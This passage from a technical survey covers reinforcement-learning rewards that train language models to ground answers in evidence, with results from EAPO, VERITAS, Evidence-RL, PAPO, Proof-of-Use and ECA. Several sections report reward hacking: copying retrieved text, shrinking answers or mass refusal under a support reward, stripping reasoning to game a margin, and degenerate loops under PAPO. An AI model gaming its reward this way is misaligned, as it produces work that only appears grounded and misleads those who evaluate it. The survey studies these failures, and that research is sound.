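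A support reward can also encourage copying, since a source always supports its own sentences. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. On a set of ambiguous questions, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the proportion of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The model's responses contained 27.6% of the reference answers, down from 45.5%. Penalizing copying made the model refuse 64.5% of the questions.

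Their fix gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that the passages support, and that add something beyond what the question implies. It also calculates a separate advantage for each sentence. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of the model's own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. EvidenceRL's grounding score doesn't exclude copied text, so a paragraph copied from the patient's record could score very well.

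### Scoring evidence before the answer

An entailment model can check whether a passage supports a sentence, but not whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model for the second check. Its method, EAPO, has the model being trained write four parts in order: an analysis of the question, word-for-word quotations from the document, reasoning from those quotations, and an answer.

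A preliminary experiment suggested that the quotations matter most. Guan and colleagues sampled several sets of quotations for each question and had a judge choose the best, which raised accuracy by 9 points. Having a judge choose among lines of reasoning did not raise accuracy. Once the quotations were fixed, 96.5% of the sampled reasoning was essentially the same.

In training, the model writes six rollouts per question. The judge compares all six sets of quotations at once and scores each from 1 to 5. The program rescales the scores within the group to between 0 and 1, and calculates

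reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × evidence + 0.6 × correctness

A response without the four parts gets zero.

EAPO is the only one of the three main methods here that explicitly rewards fuller evidence, because its judge is instructed to look for "Depth & Breadth". But the judge is given only the question and the six sets of quotations, not the document, so it can't check whether a quotation is genuine or whether all six rollouts missed the same passage. It is also instructed to treat contradictions within a set as a fault, which could penalize a model for quoting both sides of a real disagreement between sources.

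As the model improves, its rollouts become harder to tell apart, so Guan and colleagues retrain the judge every 20 steps. They keep only the examples in which a high evidence score came with a correct answer or a low score with a wrong one. Over 60 steps, the judge's accuracy at picking the best of six sets rose from 69.0% to 74.0%, where the best set is the one that overlaps most with quotations chosen by a stronger model that had seen the correct answer. With a fixed judge, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps.

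Further evidence suggests that a judge's mistakes do more harm as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge gave undeserved credit on medical questions at a rate that began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. A model trained with that judge peaked early, while one trained with a stronger judge kept improving.

EAPO's retraining can't correct every kind of mistake. Suppose the judge gives a high score to one quotation when four are relevant, and the model answers correctly from that quotation alone. The example passes the filter, and training on it reinforces the judge's mistake. If the judge rightly gives the incomplete evidence a low score, the filter discards the example because the answer is correct. The retraining therefore favours evidence that is enough for the answer over evidence that is complete.

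EAPO beat answer-only training for all three models. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of questions about long documents.

| Model | No training | Answer-only | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 53.2 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, without extended reasoning | 48.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, with extended reasoning | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 |

Raising the weight of the evidence term from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the last model's average score to 59.2, the same as with answer-only training.

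To check the quotations, Guan and colleagues took 100 questions that this model had answered correctly under both kinds of training. Three annotators, who did not know which training had produced each response, judged whether the quotations alone were enough to derive the answer. The quotations were enough in 97.3% of the EAPO responses and 92.6% of the answer-only ones. With 100 questions, a gap of about five responses could be due to chance. Because the test measures only sufficiency, a response that quotes just one of two confirming reports also passes.

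### A checklist for search agents

A search agent can retrieve the right document and then ignore it. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search results named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker, but the agent wrote that it had found no information about her husband. It searched again and answered "partner", which was her son's position in the results.

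Their method, VERITAS, checks three transitions in the agent's work:

- Information to reasoning: does the reasoning after a search take account of the results?
- Reasoning to search: does each query follow from the reasoning before it?
- Reasoning to answer: does the last block of reasoning support the answer?

Search agents' queries already followed well from their reasoning, so the VERITAS reward doesn't score that link. A judge model with 14 billion parameters decides, yes or no, whether the agent used the search results, and a program checks whether the final answer appears in the last block of reasoning. These two scores have weights of 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for a correct answer. VERITAS trains with PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group, so the weights don't cancel as they can in GRPO.

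Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over seven question sets.

| Reward | Exact answers | Reasoning uses results | Queries follow | Answer in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| Plus format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 76.4% | 15.0% |
| Plus use of results | 44.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Plus answer in reasoning | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
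| Plus both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 85.6% | 87.0% |

Rewarding the agent for using search results improved both faithfulness and accuracy. Three training runs with different seeds gave exact answers 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the baseline. The rise in faithfulness is less certain because the same judge measured it and supplied the reward. The format reward was the most harmful. The agent trained with it often searched again without discussing the results, and continued until it reached the search limit.

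The timing of the rewards also mattered. Xu and colleagues left out the faithfulness rewards for the first pass through the training data and then phased them in. When they rewarded the use of results from the start, the model's score for using results reached 76.6%, but its accuracy was only 43.3%. They suggest that the early reward kept the model from exploring different ways to search.

Like EvidenceRL, VERITAS doesn't check whether the model uses all the relevant evidence. Its judge decides only whether the reasoning considers the retrieved information. If a search returns three relevant documents and the model discusses only one, the judge can still answer yes.

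### Cost, errors and labels

The three methods put their costs in different places.

| | EvidenceRL | EAPO | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Fixed entailment model | 30-billion-parameter judge, retrained every 20 steps | 14-billion-parameter judge and a text match |
| Checks | One per source for each diagnosis or sentence | One comparison per group of six rollouts | One per search result, plus one text match |
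| Evidence about errors | Gains shrink under a second entailment model | Picks the best of six sets 69% to 74% of the time | Agrees with one annotator on 91 of 100 examples |
| Labels beyond correct answers | None for medicine, one passage per legal question | None | 27,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

EvidenceRL makes the most checks. For a patient with five sections besides the history, it makes 15 per rollout, or 120 for a group of eight, but it uses an entailment model, which is far smaller than a judge and doesn't have to write a response. EAPO's judge reasons about six sets of quotations at once, although it never reads the full document. Retraining the judge added about 2 GPU hours to the 72 that the 30-billion-parameter model needed. VERITAS produces its labels in advance, and Xu and colleagues trained the agent on 32 A100 GPUs. These figures come from different models, data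 and hardware, so they don't rank the methods by how much compute they need.

The methods also make different kinds of errors. An entailment model may reject a sound inference that takes several steps, or accept a sentence because its wording resembles the source. A judge that compares rollouts can rank them correctly while all of them are poor. VERITAS's text match fails a correct answer if the reasoning expresses it in other words, and passes one that the reasoning states without justification.

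EAPO and the medical version of EvidenceRL don't need annotations of relevant passages, so they are easier to apply to new documents. But without those annotations, neither reward can detect evidence that every rollout leaves out. A developer who needs complete evidence could use these rewards to check the model's statements and, on at least some questions, add a reward for how much of a trusted list of relevant passages the model covers.

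## Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

An answer can be supported by the source without depending on it, so a reward for support doesn't measure dependence. Several methods therefore reward dependence, using the removal and replacement tests also used for evaluation. They alter or withhold evidence during training, measure how the model's probabilities change, and reward changes in the right direction.

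A reward for changing an answer needs to distinguish corrections from new errors. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, give a model hypothetical variations of a case and then have it reconsider the original. The change in accuracy equals the share of all answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. If the model corrects 8 answers in 100 and spoils 6, accuracy rises by 2 points, but a reward for any changed answer would count all 14 changes as successes.

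### Removing part of an image

*Evidence-RL* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named EvidenceRL, trains models to answer questions about images. Its reward takes five steps.

1. The program chooses an evidence region. The training images come from COCO, a public collection in which annotators drew boxes around objects, and the program normally uses the box of an object that the question concerns. The annotators never saw the question, so the box is only a guess at where the evidence lies. The program also picks three random comparison regions of the same area that barely overlap the first.
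2. It blanks out one region at a time. The model represents an image as a grid of visual tokens, and the program replaces the tokens in the region with the average of their neighbours.
3. For each region, it calculates drop = log p(answer | full image) − log p(answer | image without the region).
4. It compares the drops: margin = tanh((drop for evidence region − mean drop for comparison regions) / standard deviation for comparison regions). The tanh function keeps the margin between −1 and +1.
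5. It calculates the reward, where g = ½ × (1 + tanh(margin / 0.2)):

reward = correctness × g + 0.1 × margin

If an answer gets equally worse whichever region is removed, it has no special dependence on the evidence. Its margin is zero and g is 0.5, so a correct answer keeps half its credit. The factor g rises quickly to 0.88 at a margin of 0.2, then levels off, reaching 0.99 at 0.5, so the model gains little by depending on the evidence more heavily. A wrong answer with a correctness score near zero can earn at most about 0.1.

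In the paper's example, two rollouts for the same question both correctly count four wheels on a car. One assumes that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back. The other finds one at the front, two at the back and a spare. The first has a g of 0.18 and a reward of 0.11, and the second has a g of 1.00 and a reward of 0.78. These figures fit a correctness score of about 0.7 for both, because the method builds that score from probabilities and a correct answer can score below 1. With margins of about −0.15 and 0.8, the rewards are

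0.7 × 0.18 − 0.015 = 0.11

0.7 × 1.00 + 0.08 = 0.78

If a group contained only these two rollouts, an answer-only reward would give both an advantage of zero, while the evidence reward would give them advantages of −1 and +1.

The formula for the drop doesn't fully explain this gap, because it uses only the image, the question and the answer, which are the same for both rollouts. The margins can differ only if the calculation also includes the text each rollout wrote before the answer, or if the random comparison regions differ.

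The signal is also noisy. On 500 counting questions, removing the evidence region hurt the answer more than removing comparison regions 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the figure was 55.0%, and in 79% of groups all the rewards were identical.

### Results on nine benchmarks

Five of the nine benchmarks test whether a model reads the image carefully, for example by counting objects or noticing an unusual detail. The other four test mathematics, science and general knowledge. *Evidence-RL* raised the average scores of four Qwen models by 1.3 to 11.3 points and lowered none of the 36 individual scores. A seven-billion-parameter model rose from 61.2 to 67.1, ahead of models trained with the other reinforcement learning methods in the comparison, although those models had different training data.

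The largest model, with nine billion parameters, provides a fairer test because every method used the same data and number of training steps.

| Training | Average of nine | HallusionBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 47.2 | 66.2 |
| Correct answers only | 61.2 | 57.9 | 36.0 |
| PAPO | 41.1 | 58.5 | 33.2 |
| Evidence-RL | 73.8 | 78.1 | 75.7 |

Evidence-RL beat answer-only training by 12.6 points on average, but about a third of that lead comes from MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge on which answer-only training greatly lowered the model's score. Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The untrained model scored 47.2 on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false assumptions, while an older, smaller Qwen model scored 68.6. Three training runs with different seeds gave nearly the same scores, so chance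 is unlikely to explain the gains.

The training also discouraged answers from general knowledge. Some questions in the science benchmark come with a blank image. One of these asked whether a cement truck has a mass of 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The model answered correctly before the training, but afterward it replied that it couldn't tell from the image. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the model is used for. On eight text-only benchmarks, average accuracy fell by only 0.27 points.

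### Repetitive loops under PAPO

PAPO, the rival method in the table, tests how much the model's response depends on the image as a whole. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) cover a random 60% of the image and calculate how much the probabilities of the model's own response change. Training then maximizes this change along with correctness. In their experiments, PAPO improved average accuracy by 4.4% to 17.5% relative to the same training without it.

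The difference has no upper limit, so a model can easily over-optimize it. When Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.02 in a seven-billion-parameter model, without further safeguards, the model began filling its reasoning with unrelated words. Unpredictable text can produce large differences between the full and covered image even when the model reads the image no better. A penalty on randomness in the model's word choices prevented this collapse. At a weight of 0.04, even that penalty failed, and covering the whole image made the collapse happen sooner.

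When *Evidence-RL* retrained PAPO on the nine-billion-parameter model, the model fell into repetitive loops. The rate of repeated segments was 25%, and 58% of responses reached the 24,000-token limit. Its score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 80.0 to 14.0. PAPO's released seven-billion-parameter model did much better in the same paper, averaging 63.8, so the method doesn't always fail, but it can fail badly on a new model.

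A model can still game a reward that compares regions. In one version of Evidence-RL, the program averaged the margin over every token of the reasoning instead of using only the final answer. The model raised that average by dropping connecting words. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 in the standard version, and its entire response to a question about beds was "The beds/2". Training rewards were higher than in the standard version, but the average benchmark score was 0.7 points lower.

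### Corrupting citations and planting a lure

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to text. It trains a search agent that can use web search, a web browser and a knowledge graph. After each search, the agent must declare whether the results are helpful and, if they are, cite them by number. The training program then alters the results and measures again how confident the agent is that they are helpful.

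- If the agent declared the results helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with text on another topic. The reward is the fall in confidence. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7.
- If the agent declared them unhelpful, the program replaces one result with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, whether or not it is true. The reward is the rise in confidence, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 earns 0.5.

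The total reward for a correctly formatted rollout is the average of three scores: one for valid citations, this sensitivity score, and one for the answer. Early in training, the answer score mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent improves, the score gradually gives more weight to correctness. If the citation score is 1 and the answer score is 0.8, the fall of 0.7 in confidence gives a total of 0.83. An agent whose confidence doesn't change still gets 0.60.

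Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with DeepResearcher+, an agent that had the same tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. A judge model graded the answers.

| Question set | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 |
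| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Only the first two sets contributed training questions. Proof-of-Use also lost less accuracy when given a useless extra tool. Its score on biomedical questions fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the score of DeepResearcher, the version trained with fewer tools, fell from 38.9 to 31.8. In a more extreme test, the researchers replaced search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent called the result unhelpful and tried another tool.

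These gains come from the full method, which includes citation rules, a reward for supported answers, and initial training on worked examples from GPT-5. The examples alone don't explain the gains, since a model trained only on them scored 45.5 on HotpotQA. The best evidence for the sensitivity reward itself is that altering two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result.

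The test also checks less than its name suggests, because it measures the agent's confidence in its verdict on whether the results are helpful, not its confidence in the final answer. An agent could judge the results correctly and then answer from memory. It can also pass by recognizing the topic without reading the relevant fact, because the replacement text is on another topic. The lure rewards the agent for judging an invented passage helpful, which would be harmful if the habit carried over to judging what is true.

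### Measuring what each document adds

The third method withholds documents instead of corrupting them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, train agents that make up to three searches and receive three passages from each. After every search, a frozen copy of the current model calculates

value = average log probability, per token, of the reference answer, given the question and the documents so far

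The frozen copy's input excludes the agent's reasoning and search queries, because the agent could otherwise raise the value by hinting at the answer in them. The method, called ECA, credits each search with the gain in value from that search onwards, so a search can earn credit for making a later one possible.

For example, in one test question, agents had to locate the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The first search returned the country's name, Cabo Verde, which may barely raise the probability of the correct answer, "central Atlantic Ocean". The agent trained with ECA then searched for Cabo Verde's location and found it. An agent trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers repeated its first query twice and answered "Cabo Verde".

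ECA has two forms. ECA-Step limits each search's gain to between −2 and +2 before adding the gains up. ECA-Horizon subtracts the value before the search from the final value, without that limit. Both divide the result by 6, the limit of 2 multiplied by the maximum of three searches. Suppose the value starts at −8 and is −4, −7 and −7 after the three searches. The gains are then +4, −3 and 0.

| Search | ECA-Step | ECA-Horizon |
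|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2 − 2 + 0) / 6 = 0 | (−7 + 8) / 6 = +0.17 |
| 2 | (−2 + 0) / 6 = −0.33 | (−7 + 4) / 6 = −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

ECA-Step gives the first search nothing, although the agent ended up better off than it started. ECA-Horizon preserves that overall gain.

The program then compares each rollout with others for the same question. If only one rollout in a group of eight finds a useful document, ordinary GRPO normalization gives it the same advantage whether the gain is small or large, just as it cancels the weights of coverage rewards. ECA avoids this by splitting the rollouts into two groups of four and comparing each rollout with the mean and spread of the other group. It also sets a minimum for the spread and limits the resulting score to between -2 and 2. It then multiplies the score by 0.1 and applies it only to the tokens of the search and the reasoning just before it. A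 search that returns nothing new can't earn positive credit.

Accuracy here is the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question sets.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.75% | 29.93% |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO, correct answers only | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| ECA-Step | 38.05% | 41.65% |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22% | 42.62% |

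ECA-Horizon beat answer-only GRPO by 1.03 points with the smaller model and 4.80 points with the larger one. The first gain could be due to chance, since scores in the DAVID-GRPO experiments varied by 1.3 points between runs. The second looks more convincing, but GRPO was a weak baseline at that size. RLOO, another method that rewards only correct answers, came within 2.06 points of ECA-Horizon.

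Where credit is assigned seems to matter more than whether there is a signal. During training of the smaller model, ECA-Horizon provided a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every rollout failed. A version of ECA-Step that credited only the words of the search query provided one in 98.0%, but its accuracy was 35.27%, lower than that of answer-only GRPO.

ECA rewards evidence that would help a model produce the reference answer, but an agent could earn full credit for its searches and then ignore the results in its own answer. *CIGPO* (2026), which also rewards gains in likelihood, found an average total gain of 4.06 for correct rollouts and 2.10 for wrong ones. It cautions that easier questions could produce the same pattern.

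### How the order of arrival decides the credit

In the bridge example, suppose that the date is a single token and that the council report and the newspaper both give it in full. The frozen model gives the correct date a probability of 0.2 with neither document and 0.8 with either one or both. The first document to arrive gains log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39, and the second gains log 0.8 − log 0.8 = 0.

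| Order of arrival | Gain for council report | Gain for newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Council report, then newspaper | 1.39 | 0 |
| Newspaper, then council report | 0 | 1.39 |

The documents contain the same information, but the one the agent finds first gets all the credit. The Shapley value would give each document 0.69, the average over the two orders. Each rollout has only one order, so the agent's reward depends on which document it finds first.

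Two documents that each give part of the answer can also produce the same total gain. If one gives the day and the other the month, the probability might rise from 0.2 to 0.25 and then to 0.8, for gains of 0.22 and 1.16. ECA-Horizon credits each search with its own gain and all later gains, so the first search scores 1.39 / 6 = 0.23 in both cases. The second search scores 1.16 / 6 = 0.19 if its document completes the date and 0 if its document repeats the date.

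A score of zero can become a penalty. Suppose the second searches in the other half of the group scored 0.1 on average, with little variation. The minimum spread is 0.25, so the search that found the confirming newspaper gets (0 − 0.1) / 0.25 = −0.4, or −0.04 after weighting. The rule against repeated results does not apply, because the newspaper is a new document.

Some methods deliberately build in this preference for the first source. *EG-GRPO* (2026) has a judge model match search results to a list of facts, and credits each fact only when it first appears. This discourages an agent from retrieving the same fact repeatedly, but it also gives the agent no credit for confirming that fact with a second source.

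### Extra computation and unnatural inputs

All these rewards require extra runs of the model during training, but they don't slow it down afterward. Most of the runs only score existing text, which is faster than writing a new response. Evidence-RL scores four altered images per rollout, or 128 for each group of 32. ECA needs at most 25 scores for a group of eight rollouts with three searches each, and fewer when rollouts find the same documents. Proof-of-Use alters only one step per rollout by default, but it also needs a model to write the lures. PAPO increased the time per training step by 19% for a three-billion-parameter model and 42% for a seven-billion-parameter one.

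Altering an input can also make it unlike anything the model normally sees, so a drop in probability may reflect the unfamiliar input instead of the loss of evidence. Evidence-RL's comparison regions help because they are altered in the same way. The choice of replacement also made a modest difference. Replacing visual tokens with the average of their neighbours separated evidence from other regions with a score of 0.669, compared with 0.641 for zeros and 0.629 for random noise, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

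A bad choice of replacement for the evidence can ruin the training. *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes after one call to a tool that locates objects. The reward measures how much less likely the reference answer becomes when the tool's output is replaced. The trained model scored 65.7 on the paper's main benchmark when the replacement was a fixed placeholder, 62.2 when it was random tokens, and only 21.2 when it was the output of a different tool. One plausible explanation is that another tool's output often contains the answer too, so the comparison penalizes useful evidence.

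The best replacement also depends on the task. For judging image quality, *Q-Hawkeye* (2026) got better results by degrading the image than by masking parts of it as PAPO does. For documents, a passage with a plausible change to the relevant fact, as in the replacement tests, would look more normal than text on another topic.

Hu and colleagues used this kind of change to test their model after training. When they edited the tool's output so that the correct answer changed, the trained model's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.9%, while its accuracy before reinforcement learning fell from 49.7% to 43.4%. Irrelevant edits had almost no effect on either model. The trained model therefore followed the changed evidence better, but without a comparison to answer-only training, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evidence reward.

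### Why dependence on one document is not breadth

A model can pass each of these tests while using only a small part of the evidence. Evidence-RL removes one region, even when the answer depends on several. Proof-of-Use alters only what the agent cited, so an agent that cites one relevant document out of four can receive the full sensitivity reward. ECA can give little further reward once the reference answer is nearly certain.

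Duplicate evidence causes the opposite error, as it does in leave-one-out tests. If two parts of an image each show the answer, Evidence-RL treats a well-founded answer as a guess. *Evidence-RL* mentions evidence spanning several regions as a possible extension.

One way to reward a model for using all the relevant facts is to list them, remove every copy of one fact at a time, and measure how much the answer's probability drops each time. The reward is the average of these drops, with each limited to 1 so that strong dependence on one fact can't make up for ignoring the rest.

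| Drop for each of four facts | Sum | Average after limiting each to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

This would take one altered run per fact. To save computation, the program could test one random fact in each rollout. That gives the right average over many rollouts but a noisier signal for each rollout.

Even this reward would not credit a fact that leaves the answer's probability unchanged, such as a second doctor's report that confirms a diagnosis. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that search agents sometimes find more of the relevant evidence without changing their answers. Rewarding the model for citing that extra evidence still requires a coverage score.

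## Rewarding the right weight for conflicting, repeated and inconclusive evidence

A model can use every relevant document and still draw too strong or too weak a conclusion. It may treat three copies of a press release as three independent sources, or present one side of a disagreement as settled. Rewards for coverage and dependence don't correct these errors, because they only measure whether the model found an item or whether the item had an effect. Scoring whether the effect was the right size requires a standard, which can be the probability that the evidence justifies or a judgement of how the answer treats its sources.

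### Evidence that changes confidence but not the answer

Suppose a first document makes "yes" 80% likely to be the right answer to a question, and a second document will move this to either 95% or 65%, with equal chance. "Yes" is the best answer in both cases, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not the model reads the second document. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct therefore gives the model no reason to read it.

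That changes if the model must also state a probability and the reward depends on how good the probability is. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. If the evidence justifies a probability of b and the model states q, the expected score is

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

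The last term is zero only if q equals b, so the model does best by stating the probability the evidence justifies. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

With the first document alone, the best expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With both documents, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 half the time and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 the other half, for an average of 0.1375. The second document improves the score by 0.0225 without changing the accuracy.

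The same calculation works for any document. Let m be the probability before reading it and b the probability afterwards. The average of b over everything the document might say is m, so

improvement = m(1 − m) − average of b(1 − b) = average of b² − m² = variance of b

In the example, b is always 0.15 away from 0.8, and 0.15² is 0.0225. A document that could move the probability twice as far would bring four times the improvement. A model that moves its probability only half as far as it should, to 0.875 or 0.725, still gets three quarters of the improvement.

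Rewarding calibration alone would not have this effect. A model is calibrated if the answers it calls 80% likely are right 80% of the time. A model that ignores the second document and always says 80% can still be perfectly calibrated.

The improvement is also small compared with the random variation in outcomes. In the example, the gain in score from using the second document rather than ignoring it has a standard deviation of about 0.11 across questions, so it takes about 100 questions for the average gain to reach two standard errors.

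### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train reasoning models to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated chance that its answer is right. If the true chance is p, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

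Without the correctness term, the average reward would be −p(1 − p), and a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would make absurd answers worthwhile again, even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit, and any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score lower on average than the absurd one.

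The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Of these questions, a third had both relevant paragraphs, a third had one, and a third had neither. The test questions had both relevant paragraphs. The table also gives averages for six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

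| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The answer-only model's Brier score equals its error rate, as it would if the model always reported full confidence. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

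A model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62%" would score about 0.24. Most of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21 could therefore come from lower confidence across the board. Only the last 0.03 or so requires telling likely answers from unlikely ones, the skill needed for the second document in the example. The test questions included both relevant paragraphs, so these figures don't show how far confidence falls when one is missing. On unfamiliar questions the model remained overconfident, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

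Damani and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They thought this might help when confidence is badly wrong, but there is a stronger reason to leave out the division. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and two rollouts give it, one with 75% confidence and the other with 85%. Both confidences are off by five percentage points, so neither rollout should have an advantage on average. The table shows the advantage of the rollout with 85% confidence.

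| | If the answer is right (80%) | If it is wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.02 | −0.08 | 0 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The Brier score works because it penalizes a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success. When every rollout gives the same answer, dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference and pushes the model towards certainty.

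Later work varies the score or the way it is optimized. The reward in *SanSi* (2026) is correctness minus the probability the model gave to its chosen option, which on average follows the gradient of the Brier score. In three training runs, it gave about the same accuracy as supervised training and a lower calibration error each time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that if the right option is known for every training example, ordinary training can optimize the scoring rule directly, without the noise from sampling answers. This approach suits a model that chooses from a fixed list without writing out its reasoning. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

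One variant of the reward in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) scores each belief an agent writes down against the belief that the evidence alone supports. The score then doesn't depend on whether the outcome was lucky, but this variant needs a teacher that can work out what the evidence supports.

### When several reports share a source

Repeated reports are a common reason for stating the wrong probability. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested models on 2,976 artificial cases in which the right probability can be calculated exactly. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issue three reports each. Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, from 0, where the reports are independent, to 1, where they always agree. The prompt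 gave the models all these numbers.

The table shows how many independent reports a group of agreeing reports from one source is worth, and how much weight Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the group.

| Correlation | Second report | Third report | All three | Weight given by Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.908 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 2.640 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 2.177 |
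| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.914 |

If the odds start out even, one report justifies a probability of 65%. Three independent reports that agree justify 86%, but three copies of the same report justify only 65%. Haiku gave copies a weight corresponding to about 86%, so it treated them almost as independent reports. Two open models gave copies even more weight (3.4 and 5.5).

A model that counts three copies as independent has an expected Brier score of 0.274 in this situation, compared with 0.25 if it read nothing and gave a probability of 50%. Double counting can therefore be worse than ignoring the evidence. A reward based on the Brier score penalizes double counting without anyone labelling the copies, as long as the training questions include copied evidence.

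A reward for each citation does the opposite. Suppose each relevant citation adds 0.1 to the reward. The last column gives the value of the same evidence, measured by how much it is expected to improve the Brier score, starting from even odds.

| Reports cited | Citation reward | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.1 | 0.023 |
| One report and two copies | 0.3 | 0.023 |
| Two independent reports | 0.2 | 0.041 |
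| Three independent reports | 0.3 | 0.058 |

The citation reward is higher for a report and its two copies than for two independent reports, although the independent pair provides almost twice as much evidence. A model trained this way would earn more by searching for reprints than by looking for a second independent report. Giving credit only for the first citation of each source removes this incentive, but it also gives no credit for a second report that is partly independent.

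Shao and colleagues tested such a rule by telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. With it, they followed the rule perfectly, and their average squared error rose by 0.044 when the reports were independent. The instruction raised Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by the same amount when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna, which tended to repeat the starting probability regardless of the reports, matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases with independent reports, yet its error fell by 0.014. It is therefore better to score the probabilities a model states than to reward it for following a count-once rule.

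Opus and Sol did well partly because they were given the correlation in numbers. With the numbers, both came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all 998 cases. In a follow-up that described the correlation only in words, Opus did so in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Real documents rarely describe the correlation even in words.

### Judging how an answer handles its sources

Many questions have no outcome to score a probability against, or need an answer that explains a disagreement. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a judge model for such questions. The judge checks an answer against the documents a search agent retrieved, in up to six steps, and stops at the first failure.

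1. A core claim cites a document that exists and is on the right topic.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources go back to at least two independent origins.
4. If the documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
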